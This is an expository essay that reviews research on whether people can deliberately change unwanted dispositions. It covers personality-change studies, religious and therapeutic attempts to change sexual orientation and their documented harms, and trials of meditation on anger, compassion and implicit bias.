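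Half of the students in each group also got help. In the first experiment, they listed three ways to change each week. Many of their plans were vague, such as "talk to more people", and they changed less than students who got no help. In the second experiment, the researchers coached students to plan specific steps. Good Medicine's *New research describes effective ways of changing long-term personality traits* (2015) gives the example of calling Andrew to ask him to lunch on Tuesday. The students also made if-then plans, such as phoning their mother if they felt stressed. They increased more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability than the control group did. If-then plans had no clear lasting effect on snacking or implicit bias, so a single success with about 75 students is weak evidence.

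*Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) pooled 12 studies by Hudson and his collaborators, with 2,238 participants. Over 16 weeks, people with a strong wish to change gained about 0.16 standard deviations more extraversion and emotional stability than people with an average wish. The difference was about 0.05 for agreeableness and openness.

Longer studies have mostly found no such link. *You can't always get what you want*, by Lücke, Quintus and colleagues, followed 382 German adults for two years. About two thirds were around 22 years old and the rest around 68. At the start, they said how much they wanted to change each trait, how important the change was to them, and how feasible they thought it was. None of the three answers consistently predicted how their traits changed. The only clear result for importance was that people who cared more about changing their agreeableness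 gained less of it. Lücke and colleagues cite three other studies with similar results. In two of them, people who wanted more of certain traits sometimes ended up with less.

Lücke and colleagues found no link over six-month periods either, which counts against the explanation that people do change but slip back when a study ends and they stop trying. Their participants got no help, but a shorter study by Hudson and Fraley had found some change even without help. The results may differ partly because of how often the researchers asked. Students who rate their personality every week, and are regularly asked how they want to change, may remember their goals and rate themselves accordingly. Someone who fills in a questionnaire once or twice a year is less likely to do this.

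Lücke and colleagues also asked participants to write about the day's most memorable experience, which they did on an average of 44 days each. Once the researchers took starting traits into account, people who wanted to be more extraverted were no more likely than others to describe a sociable situation or outgoing behaviour. So the wish may have failed to change the trait because it didn't change what people did.

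Acting against a trait can also be unpleasant. Lücke and colleagues cite a study in which less extraverted people who tried to act extraverted felt worse, more tired and less authentic. Confidence might help people persist, and *Personality traits are less stable than people think* reports that attempts succeed more often when people believe that change is feasible. But in the German study, the people who most wanted to change thought it least feasible.

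### Accepting a challenge and completing it

Hudson and colleagues tested more directly whether people have to act on their wish to change. They recruited 377 students from personality psychology courses at two American universities and asked which traits they wanted to work on over a 15-week semester. The most popular choices were emotional stability (60%), extraversion (53%) and conscientiousness (48%).

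Each week, the students accepted one to four challenges from a list for their chosen traits. A student who wanted to be more extraverted might agree to say hello to someone new, and later to introduce herself and ask two questions. The challenges for emotional stability were less direct, such as exercising or writing a journal, because the researchers thought few people could carry out an instruction like "stop feeling angry". The following week, the students reported how often they had done each challenge. They completed 79% of the challenges at least once.

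Students who completed more challenges gained more extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Agreeableness showed no clear gain, and students who completed more openness challenges became slightly less open. Accepting more challenges made little difference in itself. Among students who completed the same number, those who had accepted more did worse on every trait except openness, which suggests that accepting challenges and not completing them can backfire.

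The researchers estimate that a student who completed two extraversion challenges a week, or 30 in total, would gain 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, though the data are compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.31. The standard deviation among these students was 0.69 points on a five-point scale, so her score would rise by about 0.12 points. Over the 12 statements, this adds up to 1.4 points, which is like changing her answer from 3 to 4 on one or two of them.

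A student who started one standard deviation below average would be less extraverted than 84% of students before the challenges and about 80% afterwards. At that pace, she would need about six semesters to become average, and the study doesn't show that gains would continue for that long. But the challenges may have helped more than this suggests, since students who completed none of them became about 0.14 standard deviations less extraverted over the semester.

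The experiment did not assign students at random to complete their challenges. A student who was already becoming more confident may have found it easier to talk to strangers, so her changing personality could have led her to complete the challenges, rather than the reverse. The evidence that failed challenges backfire is also fairly weak. Students who accepted many challenges nearly always completed many (the correlation was between .83 and .94, depending on the trait), so the estimated effect of failing depends heavily on a few students who didn't.

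People may be able to change some traits without wanting to. SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* describes a later study by Hudson in which people became more conscientious by doing assigned tasks, even if they hadn't chosen to work on that trait. Similar tasks improved emotional stability only in people who had chosen to work on it. Wanting to change without acting on it was not clearly enough to change any trait.

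### A smartphone coach

*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on deliberate personality change, which used a smartphone app called PEACH. The 1,523 participants each chose one trait to increase or decrease. For three months, a chatbot gave them daily information, encouragement and small tasks. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to wait a month before starting.

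People who used the app changed more than a control group who were waiting to use it. By their own ratings, people who wanted more of a trait gained 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted less of one fell by 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (0.35), but the decreases they reported (0.22) could have been due to chance. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. However, the control group waited only one month, so there was no untreated group for comparison at the end of the coaching or at the follow-up.

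Each trait covers several narrower ones. In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) checked which of these had changed in people with the three most popular goals, which were to become less neurotic, more conscientious or more extraverted. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each group differed from the other participants at the start and how much its members said they had changed.

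| Goal | Narrower trait | Starting gap | Change after 3 months | Change after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less neuroticism | Anxiety | +1.20 | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Depression | +0.49 | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| | Emotional volatility | +1.20 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| More conscientiousness | Organisation | −0.97 | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| | Productiveness | −1.23 | +0.64 | +0.93 |
| | Responsibility | −1.14 | −0.09 | +0.19 |
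| More extraversion | Sociability | −1.11 | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| | Assertiveness | −0.40 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| | Energy level | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.17 |

Some of these changes were large. After six months, people who had wanted to be more extraverted rated themselves nearly as sociable as the other participants had been at the start, and people who had wanted to be less neurotic had closed about three quarters of the gap in anxiety. The changes in responsibility, assertiveness and energy level were small enough that they could be due to chance.

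But these figures describe only the 552 people who filled in the questionnaire at the end of the coaching, or 36% of those who began. They were slightly more conscientious than the others at the start, and people who felt the app wasn't working may have been more likely to give up. If those who dropped out didn't change at all, the average fall in anxiety after three months would be about 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.57.

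The participants' friends and relatives also saw much less change in this analysis. The only clear change they reported was that people who had wanted more extraversion became more assertive (0.40 by the follow-up), and those people had not clearly noticed this in themselves. There were fewer observers than participants, so the analysis could have missed small changes. Olaru and colleagues suggest that people who have known someone for years may be slow to revise their opinion, or may not see the situations in which the person behaves differently. For example, someone who has become more sociable with strangers may act the same with her sister. The participants may also have overestimated their own change.

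Even accurate self-ratings would not always show that the disposition had weakened. Olaru and colleagues note that questionnaires measure extraversion and conscientiousness mostly by what people do, and neuroticism mostly by what they feel. A shy man who forces himself to go to parties can truthfully report becoming more sociable, even if he is suppressing his shyness and dreads parties as much as before. The fall in anxiety is better evidence that a disposition weakened. The fall in depression is harder to interpret, because people said they had become more optimistic after setbacks and more comfortable with themselves, but not that they felt sad less often.

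Newer trials have tested similar programmes on older people. In *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, 60 people, most of whom had multiple sclerosis, were randomly assigned to use an app with regular coaching calls or to wait. Among the 44 who remained after 12 weeks, the coached group's conscientiousness had risen by 0.93 standard deviations, while the waiting group's had not changed. The trial was too small to give a precise estimate. Neuroticism, which the coaching did not target, did not improve. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* found similar effects in older and younger adults, but could not show which parts of the programme were responsible.

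### Personality change during therapy

Studies of psychotherapy cover longer periods. Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 207 studies in *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017). Most tested treatments for psychological problems, and a few tested programmes for people without any. Traits improved by about 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks, so the average person ended up with a better score than about 64% of people had at the start.

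Neuroticism improved most, openness did not clearly change, and the other traits improved slightly. In an article for clinical psychologists, Roberts reports that most of the change came in the first month of therapy, with little more after three months. This surprised him because traits normally change slowly. People with anxiety disorders changed the most and people with drug or alcohol problems the least. The kind of therapy made no clear difference, but the average study had only 91 participants, and Roberts thinks a study would need about 400 to detect the small differences one might expect between therapies.

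The rapid improvement might be a passing change in mood. People often start therapy when they feel especially bad, and someone who is depressed will probably describe herself as more anxious and less sociable than she usually is. As the depression lifts, her scores will improve even if her personality hasn't changed. Roberts's main replies are that programmes for people who were not in distress also changed traits, and that the gains from therapy lasted well over a year without fading. He grants that neither settles the matter, since too few studies measured mood and traits together.

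Another meta-analysis found that personality is very stable in psychiatric patients. This finding and Roberts and colleagues' can both be true because, as *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* explains, "stable" can mean two things. Roberts and colleagues looked at average scores, while the other researchers looked at whether people kept their positions relative to one another. If every patient at a clinic became calmer by the same amount, the average would improve but the most anxious patient would still be the most anxious. Together, the findings suggest that many patients improve somewhat while few change places with people who were very different from them.

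Most of these patients had come for help with a problem such as depression, and Roberts says few therapists set out to change anyone's personality. The trait changes may still matter for the original problem. Roberts cites a study of people treated for depression in which a fall in neuroticism explained why some did not relapse.

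## Attempts to change sexual orientation

Many religious people who rejected their attraction to their own sex spent more than ten years trying to get rid of it. They prayed, fasted, confessed to church leaders, saw therapists and dated people of the other sex. Almost none report that the attraction went away, though they tried for far longer than the students who spent a semester greeting strangers to become more outgoing.

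Same-sex attraction is not an illness, and mainstream mental health professions have rejected the idea that it is since the 1970s, according to the American Psychological Association's *APA Resolution on Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (2021). The association's earlier report, *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), calls such attraction a normal and positive variation of human sexuality and adds that people who try to change it tend to have strongly conservative religious views. Their rejection of it came largely from churches, families and communities that condemned it. But many of them had thought about it for years and sincerely wished to be without it, so for them it was a disposition they did not endorse.

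The disposition here is attraction, which is different from behaviour and from how a person labels their orientation. A gay man who becomes celibate, marries a woman or starts calling himself heterosexual may be just as attracted to men as before. Much of the disagreement about success rates comes from studies that count such changes as changes in attraction.

### Studies of people who said they had changed

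In 2001 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer reported that some gay people could become heterosexual. His report drew a lot of attention because he had played a central part in removing homosexuality from the American manual of mental disorders in 1973. For the study, published in 2003, he interviewed 143 men and 57 women by telephone for about 45 minutes each, asking about their attractions, fantasies and behaviour in the year before they began therapy and in the year before the interview. Most described a change from mostly or only same-sex attraction to mostly or only other-sex attraction, though few described a complete change.

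Spitzer accepted only people who reported at least some change that had lasted five years, so his study could not show how often attempts succeed. Myers, in *Sexual Reorientation?*, reports that Spitzer found these people "with great difficulty", helped by religious ministries and therapists who promoted change. Ex-Gay Watch, a website critical of such programmes, notes that 78% of the participants had spoken publicly in favour of efforts to change, often at their church. Someone who has publicly claimed to have changed will find it hard to admit otherwise to an interviewer, or to himself.

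At the conference where Spitzer announced his results, the psychologists Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder presented a study of people who had tried to change through counselling. Windy City Times' *Jesus Can Make You Straight* (2001) reports that 6 of their 202 participants (3%) achieved what the researchers called a heterosexual shift. Spitzer also thought success was rare. Box Turtle Bulletin (2007) quotes him wondering whether the rate was 1% or 2%, and doubting that it was 10%.

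In 2012 Spitzer withdrew his conclusion. In a letter to the journal, he wrote that he had no way to tell whether the participants were giving accurate accounts, deceiving themselves or lying. He apologised to the gay community, and to anyone who had wasted time on therapy because they believed he had proved it worked. Retraction Watch's *Controversial homosexuality “reparative therapy” paper staying put despite author’s regrets* reports that the journal did not retract the paper.

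Other positive studies have similar weaknesses. *First study to refer to ex-gays discredited* (Throckmorton) reports that an early study counted eleven people as changed, two of whom had not changed at all. *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (Sullins, 2024) found that 23 of 72 men (32%) reported shifting from mainly same-sex to mainly other-sex attraction. But the sample was an extremely religious group of volunteers who had completed their efforts to change, so it probably leaves out many who gave up.

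### Following people through religious programmes

A better design recruits people while they are trying to change and follows them whether or not they succeed. *A Longitudinal Study of Attempted Religiously Mediated Sexual Orientation Change* (Jones and Yarhouse, 2011) followed 72 men and 26 women in this way. They came from 16 ministries of Exodus International, a Christian umbrella organisation. The ministries mostly offered worship, prayer, education and group discussion.

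Six to seven years later, 61 people placed themselves in one of six categories. The table separates those who had been trying to change for less than a year when the study began from those who had been trying for one to three years.

| Outcome | Under a year at the start | One to three years at the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion: much less same-sex attraction, and substantial heterosexual attraction | 5 | 9 | 14 |
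| Chastity: little or untroubling same-sex attraction, and no sexual activity | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Still trying, with modest change at most | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| No significant change, but had not given up | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Had given up, without adopting a gay identity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Had given up and adopted a gay identity | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Exodus counted both conversion and chastity as success, which gives a success rate of 53%. But many people in the chastity group still had some same-sex attraction and did not act on it, which is suppression. The rate for conversion alone is 23%.

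Even 23% is probably too high, because people who do badly in a programme tend to leave it. The members who had already been trying for one to three years were those who had not left, and only 2 of these 32 later adopted a gay identity, compared with 10 of the 29 newer members. People also dropped out of the study itself. It began with 57 newer members, of whom only five (9%) converted if everyone who dropped out failed. Jones and Yarhouse offer this as the most pessimistic reading, because a few of those who left said they had been healed.

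Participants also rated their attractions on the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 (only the other sex) to 6 (only the same sex). The average fell from 4.1 to 3.3, but among newer members it rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.7. Attraction became more heterosexual for 31 people, less so for 22 and stayed the same for 8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sexual fantasies shifted more clearly, with 32 people moving towards the other sex and 17 away from it. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have changed anyway.

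It is also unclear what the conversions consisted of. The psychologist Warren Throckmorton, who had endorsed the first report of the study, points out that people in this group were on average attracted to both sexes both at the start and later. He thinks they mostly moved within a bisexual range or came to describe themselves differently. One man in the group called himself heterosexual but still reported "unwanted sexual attraction to men", and another later said he was gay. Jones and Yarhouse accept that some participants may have changed their identity rather than their orientation. Most of the change came between the first two interviews, as one would expect if people adopted a new label soon after joining.

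Identity can change more than attraction, even in people who aren't trying to change either. Jones and Yarhouse cite a study by the psychologist Lisa Diamond, who followed 89 young women for ten years. Twelve came to identify as heterosexual, but only three of the twelve said they were no longer attracted to women.

In January 2012, the year before Exodus closed, its president, Alan Chambers, said that 99.9% of the people he had met had not changed their orientation or reached a point where they were never tempted (reported by Throckmorton in *Alan Chambers*). Many people took this to mean that nobody changes at all. Peter Ould, who described himself as post-gay, replied that Chambers meant only that most people do not become "100% straight", and Ex-Gay Watch reports that Chambers did not disagree. The figure was an impression, not a count, but even on Ould's reading, the head of the largest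 such organisation thought that complete removal almost never happened.

### A decade of effort

*Sexual Orientation Change Efforts, Identity Conflict, and Psychosocial Health* (Dehlin, 2015) reports the largest survey of people who had tried to change their sexual orientation. It covers 1,612 current and former Mormons who had experienced same-sex attraction, and 73% of the men and 43% of the women had tried to change. The most common method was what Dehlin calls personal righteousness, which includes prayer, fasting and studying scripture. Men who used it typically began at about 17 and continued for an average of 12 years, compared with 8 for women.

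Of the 1,019 people who had tried to change, 32 (3.1%) described any change in their own words, and none said that the attraction had gone. Fifteen of the 32 said it had become weaker or less frequent. Twelve mentioned only changes in their behaviour, including one who still thought about a same-sex relationship every day. By a different measure, one of the 1,019 both identified as heterosexual and reported attraction only to the other sex. Men who had tried to change were about as attracted to men as those who had never tried (5.1 against 4.9 on the Kinsey scale).

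The participants were volunteers, and people who had happily changed may have been less interested in a survey about same-sex attraction. Dehlin advertised through conservative support groups as well as gay ones, but one of the main conservative groups refused to take part. So the true rate of partial change could be higher than 3%. Only a very large bias, though, would hide many cases of complete removal in a sample this size.

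Experiments could avoid some of these problems, but few good ones exist. The American Psychological Association reviewed research from 1960 to 2007 and found only one experiment, from 1974, that compared treated people with untreated ones. In the best early studies, some participants became less physically aroused by sexual material but were still attracted to their own sex. There was little evidence that changes in the laboratory carried over into daily life. The association concluded that lasting change is uncommon.

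The newest study, *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination* (Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues, 2026), followed 315 current and former Mormons from 2022 to 2024. The researchers disagreed about change efforts, and they published their plan in advance so that nobody could choose the analysis after seeing the results. About three quarters of the participants had tried to change their orientation at some point, and 43 were still trying in 2022 or had stopped within the previous year. Over the next two years, same-sex attraction barely changed in this group or in the others. Because the group had only 43 people, the study could have missed small effects.

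In the personality studies, people often failed to change because they didn't act on their wish. That can't explain the failures here, because these people did act on theirs. More likely, the methods had no way of affecting the attraction. Exposure therapy gives a frightened person repeated experiences that contradict the fear, but fasting provides no experience that contradicts an attraction. The failures therefore show that strong motivation and years of work are not enough without a suitable method, but they don't prove that no method could change a person's orientation.

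### Harm

Many people say trying to change hurt them. In Dehlin's survey, they described shame, depression, thoughts of suicide and a loss of faith, often because they blamed themselves when prayer didn't work. Lefevor and colleagues list studies from six countries that link change attempts to depression, self-injury or suicidality. Early treatments that paired same-sex images with something unpleasant left some patients with anxiety or a loss of sexual feeling.

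It is harder to say how much of the distress these attempts cause, because distress can also lead people to try. Lefevor and colleagues found that people who had recently been trying to change scored higher than others on a 27-point depression scale two years later (7.8 against 5.9). They take this as evidence of a continuing effect, but the gap had been larger at the start (9.7 against 6.9). Jones and Yarhouse found that average distress fell slightly over the years, though the people who were hurt most may have dropped out. There is good evidence that the attempts harm some people, but no reliable estimate of the average effect.

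### Giving up the rejection

Many people ended the conflict by accepting the attraction (re-endorsement). Among the newer members in the Exodus study, twice as many adopted a gay identity as reported conversion. Some of Dehlin's participants rated their efforts as effective because they had come to accept their attraction. One had set out to change through prayer and scripture but learned to "accept and love myself". Another went to a therapist for help changing, talked it through, and decided to accept being gay.

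For many, this meant giving up the beliefs behind the rejection. In Dehlin's whole sample, 53% had rejected their religious identity, 6% had rejected their same-sex identity, 37% kept the two apart, and 4% had combined them. *Navigating Sexual and Religious Identity Conflict* (Dehlin, Galliher and colleagues, 2015) suggests that rejecting one's sexual identity, or keeping it separate, may be hard to sustain. People who accepted a gay or bisexual identity tended to have higher self-esteem and less depression, although people who feel better may find acceptance easier.

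Most people who stopped trying to change their sexual orientation seem to have lost much of the wish to change it as well, though some may only have resigned themselves to an attraction they still didn't want. Lefevor and colleagues measured agreement with statements expressing a wish to be heterosexual, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). People who were not trying to change in 2022 averaged 2.0, compared with 3.7 among those who had recently been trying. About seven in ten of those who were not trying had tried in the past.

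This is a problem for the idea that a mind will bring its dispositions into line with its reflective judgement, because here the attraction stayed the same and the judgement changed. It is plausible that someone who never questioned what his church taught rejected the attraction only because of social pressure, and not from real reflective judgement. But others prayed and studied for a decade and still rejected it, and if we say their judgement wasn't real because they later changed it, we make the theory true by definition. Most people's values come partly from their families and communities anyway, including the values of those who reject their own racism.

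The slowness of the methods also gave people time to change their minds. If a pill had reliably redirected attraction, many of Dehlin's participants would presumably have taken it at 17 and removed an attraction they later accepted. (Drugs that lower sexual drive don't change whom a person is attracted to.) Those who took the pill might have been equally content afterwards, so their approval of the outcome can't settle whether it was right to reject the attraction or to accept it. It makes more sense to look at the reasons for each judgement. Some people rejected their attraction because they believed that it was an illness or that bad parenting had caused it, and better information could correct those beliefs. Others rejected it because they believed that God forbids same-sex relationships, which psychological evidence cannot settle.

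## Meditation and other contemplative training

Many Buddhists believe that a person can permanently lose the tendency to feel ill will or sensual craving, and their scriptures describe how. Scientific trials of meditation have mostly tested for much smaller changes, such as whether people are less angry after eight weeks of practice.

### The ten fetters

The claim is clearest in Theravada Buddhism, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. One short scripture, *Fetters*, lists ten tendencies that bind the mind. The five lower fetters are belief in a self, doubt, clinging to rites and practices, sensual desire, and ill will. The five higher fetters are passion for form, passion for the formless, conceit, restlessness and ignorance. *The Sutta List of Ten Fetters* explains that people lose them in stages:

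- A stream-enterer has lost the first three.
- A once-returner still has sensual desire and ill will, but in a weaker form.
- A non-returner has lost all five lower fetters, including sensual desire and ill will.
- An arahant, who is fully awakened, has lost all ten.

Buddhist tradition distinguishes removing a disposition from suppressing it. In one discourse, the Buddha says that a newborn baby can't feel ill will towards other beings, because it has no idea of them yet, but that it already has the underlying tendency. Later commentaries add that deep concentration suppresses such tendencies only temporarily, while insight can remove them permanently.

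The method combines ethical conduct, meditation and reflection on impermanence. On one reading of the texts, this reflection is enough to make someone a stream-enterer, but becoming a non-returner also requires mastering a state of absorption in which desire and ill will are temporarily absent. The meditator then uses the calm that follows to remove them permanently. Teachers disagree about how much absorption this takes.

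The early texts describe the higher stages as uncommon but not extremely rare. In one of them, the Buddha says that the lay followers who had died in a single village included more than 500 stream-enterers, more than 90 once-returners and more than 50 non-returners. Many Theravada Buddhists later thought that such attainments had become much rarer.

### Anger and aggression

Most trials test mindfulness meditation, in which people pay attention to their present experience, such as their breathing, without judging it. *The associations and effects of mindfulness on anger and aggression* (O'Dean, Summerell and colleagues, 2025) combined 118 studies, some experiments and others surveys. In the experiments, mindfulness training lowered anger by 0.48 standard deviations and aggression by 0.61 compared with control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person was less angry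 than about 68% of the control group.

The effects were larger when the control group was passive, usually a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they have had no treatment, while people who learn to meditate have often heard that it will make them calmer. An active control group, which does something else for the same length of time, makes the comparison fairer. The best ones also lead people to expect a benefit. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, describe a researcher who invented a placebo meditation technique, which consisted of sitting in a dark room for 20 minutes twice a day and thinking about anything at all. The researcher wrote a 71-page manual on its benefits, and an assistant who didn't know it was a placebo taught it to the control group.

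Kreplin and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults and found no clear effect on aggression. Their estimate is equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations, but the data were compatible with anything from a moderate increase in aggression to a very large reduction. Their result doesn't contradict the newer one, because they had too few studies of aggression to tell whether there was an effect.

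It is less clear that meditation itself causes the improvement. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) covers 154 studies and reports that calming activities, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. If anything that calms people down works about as well, the trials may mainly show that it is hard to be relaxed and angry at the same time. Someone whom the training had only relaxed could be as irritable as before a month later.

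Results in schools are worse. *Adolescents do not benefit from universal school-based mindfulness interventions* reports no significant effect on bad behaviour or social behaviour, whether the control groups were active or passive. But these programmes included whole classes, even pupils who did not want to change, so the trials are weak evidence about teenagers who want to lose a bad temper.

### Compassion and the ReSource Project

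In other kinds of meditation, people try to build up good feelings instead of just observing whatever comes. In loving-kindness meditation, they wish themselves and others well, starting with those they love and moving on to strangers and people they find difficult. If this made someone warm towards people who used to annoy them, it might replace ill will without any direct effort to remove it.

Kreplin and colleagues found that meditation increased compassion by the equivalent of about 0.8 standard deviations, but they gave several reasons to doubt this result. They rated none of the studies as strong, and many of the compassion trials used a questionnaire about the same feelings that participants had been told to practise. In nearly half of all the studies, researchers played up results that had narrowly missed statistical significance. In one study, they treated a result with a p-value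 of 0.069 as support when it favoured meditation, but dismissed another with the same p-value as non-significant when it didn't.

The review's results are too weak to support its best-known conclusion, that compassion rose only in comparison with passive control groups and only when one of a study's authors taught the meditation. The estimated effect was practically the same with active and passive controls, but it varied so much between the studies with active controls that it could have been due to chance. The effect was larger when an author taught the course (a correlation of 0.42, against 0.26 with other teachers or recordings), but the difference was not statistically significant. An enthusiastic author may be a better teacher, or may influence the results in other ways.

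The ReSource Project, a German study, was much larger than most of these trials and measured what people did as well as what they said. Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial*, describe its 332 participants. Two groups of about 80 trained for nine months, in three modules of three months each:

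- Presence trained attention to the breath and body.
- Affect trained compassion, gratitude and the acceptance of difficult emotions.
- Perspective trained people to observe their own thoughts and to understand those of others.

A third group of 81 did only the Affect module, and 90 people had no training. Each module began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly classes and about 30 minutes of practice a day. After each module, participants played games for real money, divided up to €50 between themselves and charities, and had chances to help another player by giving something up. The researchers combined the results of these and similar tests into a single altruism score.

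Only the Affect module clearly made people more altruistic, by 0.30 standard deviations compared with people who had no training. The average person who completed it was more altruistic than about 62% of the untrained group. However, participants described themselves as kinder and more helpful after all three modules, and changes in their self-descriptions were almost uncorrelated with changes in their behaviour (r = −0.02). The researchers suggest that some participants may have wanted to look good, while others may have sincerely believed that they had changed. Such mistaken beliefs would be a problem for any study that asks meditators whether they still have an unwanted trait.

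Compassion training can also change how people feel when they see others suffer. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of suffering. Training in empathy, which means sharing another person's feelings, made them feel worse. When the same people then trained in compassion, their negative feelings returned to their starting level and their positive feelings increased. The videos still affected them, so they had not become numb.

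### Implicit bias

In the studies of implicit racial bias, brief exercises lowered people's scores on the Implicit Association Test for a few days at most. A few trials have tested whether meditation does better. *Calm and smart?*, a review of meditation and decision making, cites two. In one, six weeks of loving-kindness practice reduced implicit bias against Black and homeless people. In the other, a ten-minute mindfulness recording reduced racial and age bias. Neither study measured whether the change lasted.

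One trial followed people for longer. Hirshberg, Flook and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating mindfulness and connection practices into preservice teacher education*, studied 88 American student teachers, most of them White women. Some took a nine-week course in mindfulness and loving-kindness that did not mention racial bias. Everyone took two versions of the test, one with children's faces and one with adults' faces. The table shows their average D scores, with positive scores meaning a preference for White faces.

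| Test and group | Before | After the course | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's faces, meditation | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Children's faces, control | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Adults' faces, meditation | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Adults' faces, control | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

With children's faces, the meditation group's bias fell significantly more than the control group's, and Hirshberg and colleagues call this the most durable reduction yet reported in adults. But the two groups had almost the same score after six months. The meditators had started with more bias, and about half of the difference in change came from the control group getting worse. With adults' faces, the two groups' changes did not clearly differ. By the end, 45% of the control group and 21% of the meditators had no score, which makes the comparison less reliable. Most of the meditators also kept practising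 together for 15 minutes a week until the final test, so the trial doesn't show what happens when people stop.

Two newer experiments found no benefit from meditation. In *Effects of mindful breathing meditation on stereotype expression* (Vieth and von Stockhausen, 2026), 96 people quickly decided whether a Black or White man was holding a gun or something harmless. In a second experiment, 69 people approached or avoided German and Turkish men who might be holding a knife. Between two rounds of the task, participants practised breathing meditation, practised muscle relaxation, or listened to podcasts, for a total of 45 minutes in the first experiment and 80 in the second. Stereotypes influenced the meditators' decisions slightly more after the training, and relaxation did better than meditation in both experiments. The same paper cites a study in which an eight-week mindfulness course had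 no effect on police officers' performance in the gun task, though those officers had shown no bias beforehand.

Feelings about particular people may be no easier to change in a single session. In *Making peace with disliked others*, Schroter and Jansen (2022) gave 69 students either a short loving-kindness meditation or an imagery exercise. The meditation did not clearly improve how students felt about public figures they disliked.

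### Weaker impulses and longer pauses

Meditation could help an angry person in three ways. It could weaken the impulse, so that less anger arises. It could widen the gap between impulse and act, so that he gets just as angry but has time to decide not to shout. Or it could change his attitude to the impulse, so that he notices the anger without being ashamed of it or struggling against it. He may still think the anger is unjustified and wish he didn't have it, so this change of attitude isn't quite re-endorsement.

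The evidence for a longer pause is fairly direct, though much of it is self-reported. Hirshberg and colleagues interviewed 25 of the student teachers who had taken the course. All said they had become more aware of their thoughts, feelings or bodily sensations, and 22 said they reacted less automatically or controlled themselves better. They still got frustrated with their classes, but typically they noticed it happening and took a breath before responding.

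Smokers showed the same pattern in an experiment. In 2009 the psychologists Sarah Bowen and Alan Marlatt exposed 123 student smokers to cues that made them want a cigarette. They taught some of the students to observe the urge without fighting it, and told the others to cope as they usually did. The two groups reported similar urges, but the mindfulness group smoked less over the following week.

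Lower anger scores in the mindfulness trials are some evidence that the impulse weakens too. But a questionnaire may not separate the three effects. Someone who notices his anger early and lets it pass will probably report being angry less often, and so may someone who has stopped brooding about it. *How mindfulness-based training improves stress-related health*, a review of trials on stress, treats monitoring one's experience and accepting it as separate skills, but most courses teach both, so it is hard to tell which helped. The average reduction, half a standard deviation after a few weeks of practice, also falls far short of eliminating ill will.

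### Long-term practitioners

A defender of the Buddhist claim could reasonably reply that nobody expects to become a non-returner in eight weeks, and that researchers should study people who have meditated for decades. Vieth and von Stockhausen cite reviews in which expert meditators were better than non-meditators at noticing and resolving conflicts between competing responses. This skill might help them catch an unwanted impulse.

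But people choose whether to start meditating and whether to continue. Suppose that 1,000 people start, of whom 200 are naturally calm, and that meditation has no effect on anyone's temper. If half of the calm people and a tenth of the others are still meditating 20 years later, the long-term meditators will be 100 calm people and 80 others. More than half of them will be calm, compared with a fifth of those who started. The same problem affects the surveys that O'Dean and colleagues reviewed, in which more mindful people were less angry. That correlation was also small (−0.23), so mindfulness was associated with only about 5% of the variation in anger.

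The Shamatha Project, an American study, partly solved this problem by randomly assigning 60 experienced meditators to a three-month retreat or a waiting list. Afterwards, the retreat group showed fewer facial signs of anger, contempt and disgust than the waiting-list group while watching film scenes of human suffering. This is better evidence that intensive practice changes emotional reactions, but only in people who already liked meditation enough to spend three months on retreat. A retreat also removes most of the things that make people angry, such as traffic and conflicts at work. Someone who feels no ill will there may still be disposed to it, like Kammerer's Emma, who was content with her husband as long as no handsome strangers came to her Scottish village.

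Researchers have recently begun to study the advanced states that the texts describe. For example, a group at Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital has scanned the brain of one very experienced meditator during states of deep absorption. Studies like this can show that such states are real and unusual, but not how common they are or whether the person is still irritable in daily life. The meditators who volunteer for these studies are also even less typical than long-term meditators in general.

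### Misconduct by teachers

Some of the most senior meditation teachers have behaved very badly. Sogyal Rinpoche, a Tibetan teacher and bestselling author, founded the international organisation Rigpa. In 2018 a lawyer asked by Rigpa to investigate concluded that Sogyal had subjected some of his close students to serious physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Joshu Sasaki, a Japanese Zen master, taught in California for about 50 years. In 2013 a council of other Zen teachers reported that he had groped and sexually harassed female students over several decades.

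Cases like these are strong evidence that decades of practice and respect within their tradition don't guarantee that people are free from craving or ill will. They don't show how often practice fails, because nobody knows what share of teachers have abused students, and many victims never come forward. Power may also have made abuse more likely, since a teacher whose students treat everything he does as wise has more opportunities than most people to act on an impulse, and fewer people to stop him.

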